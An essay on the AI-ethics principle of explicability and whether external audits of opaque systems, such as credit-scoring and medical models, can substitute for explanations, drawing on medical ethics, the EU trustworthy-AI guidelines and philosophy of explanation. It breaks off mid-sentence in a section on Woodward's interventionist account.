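# Explicability requirements for AI systems and whether external audit can satisfy them

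## What explicability asks for and what an external audit is

Explicability is a principle in artificial intelligence (AI) ethics. It requires that people be able to understand how an AI system works, and that an identifiable person or organisation answer for how it works. An external audit is an examination of an AI system by a party independent of its builders and users. Many AI systems are hard or impossible to explain, and regulators, companies and researchers have proposed audits to oversee them anyway. It is an open question whether an audit can replace the missing explanation.

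A bank might use a software company's credit-scoring model under a contract that forbids the bank to look inside it. A woman applies for a loan, the model gives her a low score, and the bank turns her down. When she asks why, the loan officer does not know and cannot find out. The bank does have a report from an outside auditing firm, which ran the model on several thousand past applications and found that it predicted defaults about as accurately as the software company had promised, with no large difference between men and women. The report may be entirely correct, but it contains nothing about her application. A hospital that buys a program for ranking patients by urgency is in much the same position when a patient asks why he had to wait. Whether the report is enough depends on what the bank and the hospital owe these people, and discussions of that usually start from medical ethics.

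### A fifth principle for AI

In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook that first appeared in 1979, the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles for medicine:

- Respect for autonomy: let patients make their own informed decisions.
- Non-maleficence: do not harm them.
- Beneficence: act for their good.
- Justice: share out the benefits, risks and costs of care fairly.

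Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, asked how well this list applies to AI. They compared six prominent sets of AI principles from 2017 and 2018, which contained 47 principles in total, and found that the four medical principles covered much of their content. The remaining demand, which all six documents made in some form, was for people to understand AI decision-making and hold it to account. The Asilomar principles called this "transparency", a House of Lords report called it "intelligibility", and the guidance of the engineers' association IEEE referred to both transparency and accountability.

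Floridi and Cowls gathered these demands into a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). They want AI systems to be intelligible to non-experts, such as patients and business customers, as well as to experts, such as product designers and engineers, so a technical file that only an engineer can read would not be enough.

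They also argue that the other four principles depend on explicability. Nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm without understanding what it does. People cannot sensibly decide whether to hand a decision to an AI system without knowing how it would act in their place. After a serious failure, justice requires knowing whom to hold accountable, which requires an adequate understanding of why the failure happened. If Floridi and Cowls are right, an audit that named a responsible company but did not explain the failure would not fully deliver even accountability.

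Medical ethics has no separate principle of explicability and places the duty to inform patients under autonomy. Philosophers disagree over whether AI needs one.

### The fallback clause in the European guidelines

Floridi was also a member of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group adopted explicability as one of four principles, along with respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, and fairness.

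Under the guidelines' paragraph on *Explicability*, those responsible for a system must make their processes transparent, communicate openly what the system can do and what it is for, and explain its decisions, as far as possible, to the people it affects directly or indirectly. The group argues that people cannot properly contest a decision without this information. It acknowledges that an explanation of why a model produced a particular output, and which inputs contributed to it, "is not always possible". For these black-box cases, the group relies on "other explicability measures", such as traceability, auditability and transparent communication about the system's capabilities, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

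So the group let auditability count as a form of explicability, without specifying what an audit must find or who must get to read the results. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as the capacity of a system, including the processes around it, to undergo independent evaluation against predefined standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. By this definition, a bank's system could be auditable even if no one ever audited it. The group also left open whether an accuracy figure, which the loan applicant's bank already has, would be enough. A usable standard would have to test whether the result answers a how or why question, is true of the system in use, reaches the person owed it, lets that person act, and names who is responsible.

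The proviso about fundamental rights complicates this, because somebody has to establish that the system respects those rights, most likely through an audit if the system is a black box. The same audit would then have to show that the fallback is permissible and also serve as the fallback.

The guidelines later give auditing a different role. Pratesi and Straccia, in their summary of the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, list the seven practical requirements that the group derived from its principles. Explainability comes under transparency, and auditability comes under accountability. PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, guidance from a European research project, restates the auditability requirement. It says that evaluation by internal and external auditors, and access to their reports, can make the technology more trustworthy, and that systems that affect fundamental rights should be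 open to independent auditing, though companies need not always disclose their business models and intellectual property. All this concerns who answers for the system. Only the fallback clause also requires auditing to make up for a missing account of how the system works, and the group did not explain in that paragraph how it could.

Verma and colleagues' survey reveals a further difficulty, although their definition seems to avoid it. They count the opacity of complex models among the main technical barriers to auditing, and treat explainability as one of the things that make an audit effective. If so, the expert group's substitute for explanation works least well in the cases the group intended it for.

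### What makes an audit external

Definitions of an audit differ more in wording than in substance. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as an evaluation of performance against expected behaviour, as part of a broader accountability process. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, describes a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. In both cases the auditor compares a system, or the organisation behind it, with what someone has claimed or required. An external audit of an AI system is therefore a systematic assessment of the system against stated claims or standards, by a party independent of its developer (who builds it) and its deployer (who uses it to make decisions).

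The basic result of this comparison is a finding that a claim holds or does not. An auditor can confirm that a model rejects men and women at similar rates without knowing how it arrives at its scores. An audit bears on intelligibility only if the claim is about how the system works, such as the software company's assurance that the model does not use an applicant's postcode. If nobody has made such a claim and no standard requires one, an audit can be thorough without explaining the system.

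What an audit covers also depends on whose claims the auditor examines. Brundage and his co-authors restrict their proposal to developers. They add that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on, and that audits of developers need to be paired with assessments of particular deployments. In the loan case, for example, an audit of the software company would not cover the cut-off score the bank chose or whether loan officers ever overrule the model, while an audit of the bank alone would leave the software company's claims about the model unchecked.

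The terms for an auditor's independence cause more confusion, because writers use the same words for different arrangements. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires it and "third-party" if it does not. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls an auditor hired by the developer "second-party". Raji and her co-authors report a convention under which such an auditor can be "third-party", and give the example of the non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. However, they reserve "external oversight" for outsiders without employment or contractual ties to the company.

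| Source | The company's own staff | A firm that the company hires | An outsider with no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and Alur | Internal | External | Third-party |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | First-party | Second-party | Third-party |
| Raji and colleagues | First-party, internal | Often third-party, but not external oversight | External oversight |

Raji and her co-authors sensibly conclude that one should judge an audit by how it is arranged and ignore what it is called. A fee need not make an auditor dependent, but a developer who pays the auditor, picks it, sets the scope and controls publication has taken away most of its independence. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and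 industry.

An external audit is easy to confuse with an internal review, which the developer's or deployer's own staff carry out. Staff usually have better access than any outsider, but companies rarely share the results, and the public has little trust in them, as Verma and her co-authors note.

Cen and Alur list certification as one purpose of an audit, alongside testing for legal compliance, checking a developer's claims, monitoring an organisation's internal practices and finding vulnerabilities. A certificate reduces the auditor's findings to a statement that the system met a standard, but a full audit report can contain much more. Brundage and his co-authors want it to set out the audit's scope, the degree of confidence in it, its conclusions, the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which they remain valid, and recommendations for fixing problems. The full text would go to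 the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator. The company could publish a redacted or summarised version, which is all the refused loan applicant would see, if she saw anything.

Explanation tools are software that estimates which inputs influenced a given output. A bank can run one without an auditor, and the result concerns the single decision the applicant asked about, but it may be wrong. According to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), an explanation must contain enough information for people to check its validity and support an objection, so sounding plausible is not enough. An applicant can hardly check a tool's output against a model she cannot see. An auditor might be able to, in which case the tool could supply the explanation and the auditor could test whether it is true of the model.

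### How much an auditor can see

What an auditor can establish depends on the access the developer and deployer provide. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. The auditor of the credit model could resubmit the woman's application with a higher income and see whether the score changes. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words.

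White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes along the way. The auditor can then study the internal mechanism behind an unwanted output, or train the model a little further to see whether it has harmful abilities that ordinary testing did not bring out. Casper and his co-authors also describe a "de facto" version, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its weights. A developer who fears theft therefore has reason to arrange white-box access carefully, but less reason to refuse it altogether.

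Outside-the-box access is access to what surrounds the model: documents, source code, training data, logs, internal test results, and staff. It is separate from access to the model itself. An auditor may read the complete training records without seeing inside the model, or have the weights and know nothing about the training data. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box, so an audit report that mentions only "white-box access" leaves it unclear whether the auditor saw the data.

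These levels of access serve one half of explicability better than the other. Queries and weights help an auditor understand how the system works, but they do not reveal who approved its release, who knew about a fault, or who decided to leave it alone. An auditor can learn that only from the kind of material that Brundage and his co-authors list under governance: board minutes, approval emails, organisation charts, and interviews with staff. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit, partly because an auditor can attribute what it reveals to the system with certainty. Yet they concede that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether the developer followed good practice, and that it may not provide what a person needs for legal recourse.

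Most third-party evaluations nonetheless still relied on black-box access in January 2026, according to Brundage and his co-authors. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels and can rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and his co-authors consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Two reports with the same favourable conclusion can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust, and readers can tell them apart only if the auditors disclose what access they had.

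### Why a system is closed

More access does not always help, because systems are opaque for different reasons. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) looked at systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, and distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, where the information is available but the person looking at it lacks the training to read it. The third comes from machine learning itself, from the characteristics of the algorithms and the scale at which people apply them. A model may combine a very large number of inputs in ways that don't match human reasoning, and even its makers may be unable to say why it gave one output and not another.

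An external auditor can overcome both secrecy and technical illiteracy. A software company that refuses to show its model to the bank or the bank's customers may still show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The bank or the hospital would hire the auditor for their ability to read code and statistics.

Both cures work first for the auditor. The applicant has not signed the confidentiality agreement or acquired the skill, so she learns only what the auditor is allowed to tell her and can explain in words she understands. Floridi and Cowls's insistence on intelligibility for non-experts therefore becomes a practical problem, because someone has to do the translating and the developer has to permit it.

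Even a skilled auditor with full access may be unable to explain a complex model. White-box methods can sometimes recover part of a model's mechanism, and a small credit model may be quite readable once the auditor can inspect it. But an auditor can have every weight of a large neural network and still find nothing that a loan officer would recognise as a reason. A more skilled auditor would not help much if the people who built the model do not know the reason themselves.

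## Whether medical ethics supports a duty to explain

Doctors often cannot explain how their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and after decades of using lithium they are still uncertain why it stabilises mood. Few people think these doctors did wrong, because experience and testing had shown what the drugs do. Some philosophers and bioethicists conclude that medicine, the source of four of the five principles of AI ethics, offers little support for the fifth, explicability. If they are right, an external audit that resembled a clinical trial would be enough, even if the auditor could not explain the model.

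### The comparison with drugs

The argument has four premises:

1. Doctors may prescribe a drug whose mechanism nobody knows, as long as trials have shown it to be safe and effective.
2. The trials are what justify the prescription. A theory of how the drug works adds little and is often less reliable than the trials.
3. An opaque AI system resembles such a drug in the respects that matter.
4. Testers can measure how accurate an AI system is, much as they can measure what a drug does.

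It follows that a well-tested AI system needs no explanation either.

Medical history gives some reason to trust trials over theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. This explanation was clear and plausible, but a series of trials eventually showed that it was false. The way doctors think supports the comparison between drugs and AI systems. Doctors routinely adjust treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways no trial has covered, and they may be unable to say how they arrived at the adjustment. Defenders of the argument see little difference between this and an opaque model, except that the model is easier to test.

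They also think that insisting on explanations can do harm. If a model that doctors can understand misses more tumours than one they cannot, choosing it harms patients. The phrase "lethal prejudice" comes from this side of the debate, and *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the charge. The charge assumes that understandable models are less accurate, which is not always so. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites several empirical comparisons that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A hospital that wants to justify an opaque model by its accuracy should therefore have to show that it tried an understandable one and got worse results.

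The argument also sets a strict standard for testing. Its defenders would allow an opaque system only for the specific tasks on which someone has tested it. They want developers to test it on several datasets from different settings, then compare it with ordinary care in a prospective trial that measures outcomes that matter to patients. After that they want regular audits, because clinical practice changes. The auditor of the credit model ran it on several thousand past applications, which by this standard is only an early stage of testing.

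### What a patient must be told

Doctors may prescribe drugs whose workings they cannot explain, and the rules of informed consent allow it. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2021), in *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, list five elements of consent: the doctor discloses the relevant information, the patient can understand it, the patient is competent to decide, the choice is voluntary, and the patient makes it. None of these requires the doctor to explain how a treatment works. Patients have traditionally had a right to know which technology a doctor will use and what its benefits, risks and costs are, but not how it works inside. A patient can consent to lithium once she knows what it tends to do for people with her condition. A trial-like audit could provide the same sort of information about an AI system, such as how often it misses a tumour or raises a false alarm.

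But she can also ask her doctor why he thinks she needs lithium. He can answer by pointing to her symptoms, her history and the diagnosis they support, even though the drug's mechanism is unknown. When a hospital uses an AI system for diagnosis, the system takes over the part of the doctor's work that he could explain. The comparison with drugs is therefore weak for diagnosis, which is one of the main things hospitals want AI for.

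Ursin and his co-authors think doctors owe patients this second kind of explanation. In their view, a doctor must go beyond disclosure by considering how a finding came about and making a real effort to convey it at the patient's level of knowledge. They examined seven position papers that associations of radiologists and radiographers published between 2018 and 2020. All seven cited the opacity of AI systems as a reason for wanting something like explicability, and the common view was that the radiologist remains responsible for the result. French radiologists were the strictest, writing that if a doctor cannot explain an algorithm's result to the patient, the doctor must not use it, even as a second opinion. These papers are good evidence of what one profession believes it owes its patients, but weaker evidence that the belief is correct, since, as Ursin and colleagues observe, radiologists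 also worry about being liable for a machine's errors.

Defenders of the drug comparison can reply that doctors often construct their reasons after deciding. Psychologists have found that people are poor at identifying what caused their decisions, and a dermatologist who thinks a mole looks malignant may struggle to say why. One answer is that we can explain a doctor's decision by their training, guidelines and professional habits even if the doctor cannot explain it, whereas a model has learned from data without absorbing any such norms. Buijsman gives another answer, that colleagues can examine a stated reason and reject it, however it came about. This second answer seems stronger because it does not depend on doctors knowing what caused their decisions. But it may also count against strict critics of AI, because if an imperfect human explanation is useful when others can check it, an imperfect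 explanation of a model may be useful too. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations that only approximate a model's reasoning can still improve clinicians' working understanding of it and help them justify decisions that draw on it.

### Whether a good result carries over to another hospital

A doctor can learn something from a drug trial run in another city because human bodies are broadly alike, but patients in the clinic often differ from those in the trial. An AI system has a further problem because it learns from records, which reflect how a particular set of hospitals treated people.

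In a much-discussed case, researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked people with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The records correctly showed that asthmatic patients died less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment had saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn that treatment from asthmatic patients.

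Critics of opaque systems say that anyone with some medical knowledge would have noticed this fault once they saw how the model treated asthma, and that a model nobody can inspect may hide many similar faults. Defenders of the drug comparison answer that the network accurately predicted who dies under normal care, which was the question it had learned to answer. They say the mistake would be to use it for a different question, and that a rule limiting systems to tested uses would prevent this. This is a fair reply, but whoever describes the tested use would have to be very precise. "Predicts death from pneumonia" would not be enough. The description would have to include how the hospital treats asthma, and nobody would think to include that unless they already suspected it mattered.

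Other failures show up only in testing. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) describes a system that classified moles better than dermatologists did but performed poorly on dark skin. Skin colour was not one of the system's reasons for its classifications, so explaining those reasons would not have revealed the problem. An auditor would find it by measuring accuracy separately for different groups. Local testing matters for the same reason. Outside auditors found that a commercial sepsis model did worse at their hospital than its developer had reported.

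Even a model that stays accurate may not improve decisions, because a person usually decides whether to follow its output when treating a patient. Buijsman collects experiments on how people use AI advice. In one, by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was right 85 per cent of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75 per cent of the time, apparently because they paid less attention. They spent less time on the task and clicked less. People can also trust a system too little. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of cases.

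An audit that measures only the model's accuracy would miss both effects, but a proper trial would capture them because it would compare the decisions people make with and without the system. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results once these effects are counted, its results give no reason to avoid it. Explanations may not help anyway. In most experiments, showing people which inputs mattered, or which change would have altered the output, has made little or no difference to how well they use a system. Buijsman thinks this is because these methods do not yet give people real understanding, and points to a few studies in which explanations designed for the task did reduce blind reliance. That may be right, but there is still little evidence that better explanations would help.

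### Whether credit and parole resemble treatment

The case for testing is strongest in medicine, where doctor and patient want the same thing. A bank scores applicants to protect its own money, and a parole board considers public safety as well as the prisoner's interests. Patients can usually refuse a treatment they distrust, but a loan applicant who distrusts the score can only go without the loan, and a prisoner cannot opt out of a risk assessment. Informed consent therefore protects applicants and prisoners much less than it protects patients, and they have a greater need for reasons afterwards.

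Testing is also harder than in medicine. In a drug trial, researchers follow both the patients who received the drug and those who did not. A bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid, and a parole board that keeps a man in prison never learns whether he would have reoffended. To find out, the bank would have to lend to some people it expected to default, and the board would have to release some prisoners it considered dangerous. Banks might do this on a small scale, but it is difficult to imagine a parole board doing so.

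Even perfect information about outcomes would not show whether a decision was made for acceptable reasons. Robbins imagines a police officer who tells a judge that an offender is high-risk. If the officer's reason is that the man threatened further violence while in custody, the judge can take it into account. If the reason is that he is dark-skinned and looks menacing, the judge should reject the label even if the man really is dangerous. A racist reason makes a sentence unjust even when the sentence is otherwise correct, whereas a drug can work just as well when no one knows why it does.

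Buijsman discusses several philosophical accounts of what a person loses when a decision comes without reasons. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to speak up for their own interests, both in planning how to deal with a system of rules and in challenging its mistakes. Lazar argues that those who use AI to exercise power over others owe them explanations if that power is to be legitimate. Both arguments apply even when the decisions are accurate. Buijsman adds that information about a system's goals, performance, biases and appeal procedures lets people object to the system as a whole, without an account of its inner workings. An audit could publish all of this information, which would help the refused applicant campaign against the bank's use of the model but not argue that the bank was wrong about her.

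### Which decisions need reasons

Whether medical ethics requires AI systems to be explainable remains open, and the answer seems to depend largely on what a system is for. In *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024) reviewed the published arguments for and against requiring explainability in systems that support doctors' decisions, and found no clear agreement. Blackman (2025) also reviewed the arguments and found a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

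Robbins argues more generally that it is a mistake to require explanations of AI systems as such, because the need for a reason comes from the decision and the harm it may do. He asks his daughter for a reason when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. In the same way, a program that plays Go need not explain its moves, and a bank can use an opaque model to flag a card payment as suspicious, since the customer can confirm that the payment was genuine. He also has no objection to a system that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, which recognised 93 per cent of cases against the human operators' 73 per cent and was on average 30 seconds faster. At worst, he says, it misses an arrest that the operator would have missed anyway, although he mentions the concern that operators may take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. The experiment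 with the recruiters suggests that this concern deserves more attention than he gives it.

Refusing a loan does require a reason, and Robbins argues that the reason is owed to the person using the system, so that a human stays in control of the decision and can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the algorithm's recommendation. An applicant told that her debts were too high for her income probably does not know whether they justified a refusal, but a loan officer does. Robbins allows that she may have a claim to the explanation on other grounds, such as finding out what to change before she applies again, but he does not think that telling her puts anyone in control of the algorithm.

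Robbins then argues that explainable machine learning defeats its own purpose. To check an explanation, the loan officer has to know which considerations are acceptable. But if the bank already knows them, it can write them into an ordinary program, whose reasons anyone can read, and does not need machine learning. This does not follow, because a bank may know that income and debt are acceptable grounds and that race is not, without knowing how much weight to give each acceptable ground or how they interact. It could use machine learning to find the weights and still reject any result that rested on race. Robbins's argument works better as a warning to banks that adopt an opaque model where simple rules would do nearly as well.

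His account implies that most audits do not provide explicability. He considers the approach of describing a model through its training data, its designers' intentions, its bias tests and its performance, which is roughly what an audit report contains. He says this information may help society decide whether to use the model for a given purpose, but it does not amount to explicability because it leaves out the considerations behind a particular decision.

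### A fifth principle or a consequence of the other four

Some critics besides Robbins accept that explanations matter but see no need for a separate principle. Ursin and his co-authors trace each reason for explicability back to the four existing principles of medical ethics. Doctors need to understand a result so that they can catch errors, which falls under avoiding harm and doing good. Patients need to understand it so that they can decide, which falls under autonomy. A patient denied treatment may demand to know why, which falls under justice. Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion from the meaning of the word "principle". They take a moral principle to be a general norm about something worth pursuing for its own sake. Explicability always serves another principle, so they describe it as a condition of knowledge that people must meet to apply the real principles, or as a demand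 that follows from them.

Defenders of the fifth principle reply that this standard is too demanding. On an older understanding, the four principles have authority because they lie between abstract moral theories and practical decisions, so people who disagree about theory can still agree on them. Explicability can occupy the same position, since nearly every moral theory holds that professionals should understand the tools they are responsible for. It also would not be the first principle meant to support the others. Bioethicists have already discussed a "mutuality" principle, under which people should arrange matters so that the other principles do not conflict.

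The defence shows that explicability could be a principle, but this matters less than the length of the dispute suggests, because both sides agree that explanations serve other ends. The important question for an auditor is whether something else could serve those ends equally well. Thorough testing might be enough to avoid harm, which would make an explanation optional, but no error rate, however low, can give a patient the justification that justice requires. Ursin and colleagues therefore ask for more than many audits can deliver, even though they reject explicability as a fifth principle.

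### Cheon's two-sided duty

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, tries to keep what is right in both the drug comparison and the criticism of it by treating explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Bioethicists usually understand the four medical principles the same way. A doctor normally has to respect a patient's wishes and prevent harm, and when the two conflict she has to judge which matters more.

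The duty applies to morally significant uses of AI, and Cheon concentrates on those that assess a person's abilities or character, such as sentencing and job interviews. Several things can outweigh it:

- Accuracy: in medical diagnosis, an opaque system may save patients from serious errors.
- Speed: emergency services may have no time to wait for a detailed explanation.
- Privacy: a full explanation of a hiring decision might reveal sensitive facts about an applicant.
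- Fairness: a simple, readable model may lean on features that stand in for race or gender.

The last of these is less convincing than the others, because a readable model at least lets an auditor see the offending feature. Cheon also says that the legitimacy of a trade-off depends on whether the people affected by the decisions accept or consent to it. A hospital could ask its patients, but a bank that withholds reasons because its opaque model predicts defaults better has probably not asked the people it turned down.

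Several parties share responsibility for meeting the duty. Developers are the most directly responsible, since only they can make the system explicable. The organisation that orders the system must insist that they do so, and regulators must make sure that it happens. Cheon thinks earlier writers were wrong to look for a single answer to the question of who should receive the explanation. It is owed both to the people who decide with the system's help, such as loan officers, and to the people they decide about, and the two groups need it for different purposes.

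Decision-makers need an explanation of an AI system to use it autonomously. Suppose a diagnostic system reports skin cancer, and the doctor doesn't know how it works or when to doubt it. She has no good grounds for following or ignoring the result, and Cheon asks how she can then be accountable to her patient for the diagnosis. To decide for herself, she needs to know what the system does, what it can do and where it fails.

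Cheon departs from the drug comparison here, arguing that affected people need an explanation so that their trust is warranted. Pills of unknown mechanism need no explanation if people can justifiably trust them and users know when to take them and when not to. Opaque algorithms tend to fail both conditions. Trust is more than reliance, because a friend we trust can betray us, while we are only disappointed when a clock we rely on stops. On the account Cheon adopts, a trustworthy party must be both competent and responsive, meaning that it treats the other person's dependence on it as a reason to act well. A pill or a program cannot be responsive, but the people and institutions around it can, so a patient is really trusting the whole arrangement of manufacturers, doctors, testers and regulators.

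Competent people and a sound system of testing are enough for pills, but Cheon argues that they are not enough for decisions in which fair process matters. An applicant expects the bank not only to predict correctly but also to judge her without bias and on acceptable grounds. If nobody can tell what the decision was based on, nobody can assure her that the bank did so, and a reliable model may therefore still be untrustworthy.

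Cheon's argument is sound for individual decisions but weaker for the system as a whole. If sound testing can make a pill trustworthy, an independent external audit for bias might make an algorithm trustworthy too. Such an audit needs no explanation of the model, and it would give the applicant some assurance that the bank does not systematically disadvantage people like her. It would not assure her that the grounds for refusing her were acceptable, because a model can treat two groups equally on average and still refuse someone for an absurd reason.

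Cheon also answers Robbins's point that the applicant could not evaluate a reason if she had one. The applicant may need help or background knowledge, but that shows only that the explanation is not enough on its own. She could take it to a debt adviser or a lawyer, who would have nothing to evaluate without it.

It is also unclear whether anyone can fulfil the duty at present. Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that explainability should meet certain conditions before it counts as a moral requirement, and especially before it counts as a legal one, and that it often fails to meet them and perhaps cannot. Cheon's duty can be relaxed in such cases, but if it were relaxed whenever explanation was difficult, it would not cover the systems that most need explaining. Buijsman suggests explaining the decision and leaving the system opaque. One health insurer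 lets a model approve claims automatically but not reject them. An employee assesses every claim the model does not approve, without AI assistance, and can give reasons for a rejection. The bank could do the same with loans. However, the employee knows that the model did not approve the claim, which may influence the result, so the arrangement depends on the employee's ability to judge independently.

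### What each view would require of an audit

If the drug comparison is right, an auditor has to prove that the system is reliable. For the hospital's program that ranks patients by urgency, this would require a trial in that hospital that compares the program's ranking with the one nurses produce on their own and counts how many patients come to harm under each. The auditor would report exactly which uses the trial covered and when the hospital should repeat it. The man who asked why he had to wait would learn how often the program makes mistakes, and on this view he is owed no more than that.

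Robbins would first have the auditor check what the system is for. For a fraud alert, proof of reliability would be enough. For a loan refusal, the loan officer must be able to see the considerations behind the applicant's score. If the auditor finds that she cannot, the auditor should recommend that the lender stop using the model for refusals.

Cheon's concern for decision-makers leads to a more practical document, closer to the leaflet in a box of pills. It would list the kinds of applicant the model tends to score wrongly, the information the model isn't given, and the cases in which the loan officer should disregard its score. An auditor can produce much of this by testing the model, without understanding its internals. If the bank followed the insurer's example, the auditor would also have to check that officers decide for themselves, perhaps by giving some of them a mix of cases without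 revealing which ones the model had not approved.

An auditor would find it much harder to supply what Cheon and Ursin et al. want the affected person to receive. If the bank claims that accuracy outweighs its duty to explain, an auditor can test the claim by building a readable model and measuring how much accuracy is lost. The claim fails if the loss is small, and even if the loss is large, the bank still needs the acceptance of the people it scores. Where nothing outweighs the duty, the bank owes the woman who was refused a loan the grounds for her refusal, in terms that she or an adviser can dispute. To supply those grounds, the auditor would need a way to derive a true explanation of a single case from the model's behaviour.

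## What counts as an explanation when only behaviour can be seen

An auditor who cannot look inside the credit model can still submit thousands of applications and record the scores. Whether those records could explain why the woman was refused credit depends on what counts as an explanation.

### Five things people call an explanation

| What people call an explanation | An example from the loan case | What someone has to examine |
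|---|---|---|
| The mechanism inside the model | The network combines several inputs into an internal measure of recklessness, which lowers the score | Weights and activations |
| The input change that would alter an output | With 4,000 euros less debt, she would have passed | Inputs and outputs |
| The cause of a pattern across many outputs | Applicants from one district score low because the old records contain few repaid loans from there | Outputs, training data and how someone collected the data |
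| The purpose and limits of the system | The model predicts default within two years and is unreliable for the self-employed | Documents and test results |
| The justification for using it | The bank chose the model because it predicted defaults better than loan officers did | Documents, test results and the people who decided |

Only an explanation of the mechanism always requires looking inside the model. An explanation of what caused a pattern sometimes does, but the cause may lie outside the model. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program, any of which a person can have without the others. Functional transparency is knowledge of the program's algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge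 of what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

Creel's example of a problem with data is the risk score that some courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. These scores often rely on the number of earlier arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crime, the score reflects that bias, but the bias isn't visible in the algorithm or the code. An auditor who had every weight but no information about the data could describe exactly what the model does with arrests and still miss the bias.

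Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, sorts explanations by the question they answer, using a scheme David Marr devised for the study of vision. For a credit model, the "what" question is which risk score the model gives each combination of inputs. The "why" question is which regularity in the world the scores track, such as a link between low income and missed payments. The "how" question is which steps lead from input to output, and the "where" question is which physical components carry them out. Zednik argues that an investigator can answer "what" and "why" by "looking out" at the system's surroundings, but has to look inside the system to answer "how" and "where". In his view, auditors and applicants mostly need to know why, while developers need to know how because they have to repair the system.

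He illustrates this with a story that is probably apocryphal. A neural network learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones, but all the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunny weather and all the enemy tanks under cloud. The network classified the photographs correctly by detecting the weather. An army can see that it should not fire based on the network's output without knowing how the network detects clouds.

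Zednik's division is based on the kind of answer people need, which doesn't quite match the access an auditor needs to find it. One of his methods for answering "why" questions, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards through a network's weights to find the pixels most responsible for a classification. An auditor with only black-box access would instead have to change the sky in the photographs and see whether the classification changed.

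A justification for using a model can be sound even if nobody has any of the other explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a model known only through its predictions to an oracle. People can have good reasons to believe an oracle, such as its past accuracy, but those reasons have nothing to do with the content of the prediction. The comparison with drugs requires only reasons of this kind.

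### The case that behaviour already explains

Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) gives the best philosophical support for explaining a system from outside. Woodward holds that to explain something is to show what it depends on, so that one can answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. He considers this both necessary and sufficient for an explanation.

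The dependence must be causal. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but moving the needle by hand does not cause one, so the barometer reading does not explain the storm. Woodward's test is an intervention, a change to one factor that affects the outcome only through that factor and is not correlated with the outcome's other causes. The relationship must hold under at least some such changes. A formula linking a plant's height to its water and fertiliser can explain the height even though it no longer holds if someone heats the plant to 1,000 degrees.

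An auditor with black-box access can run such interventions more cleanly than most scientists. She can resubmit the woman's application with a lower debt and every other field unchanged, which no economist could do with a real household. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, adapts a later version of Woodward's account to AI systems. Let *b* be the model and *x*₁ the woman's application. A rule *G* explains her score if:

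- *G*(*x*₁) equals *b*(*x*₁) to within a chosen margin of error, and
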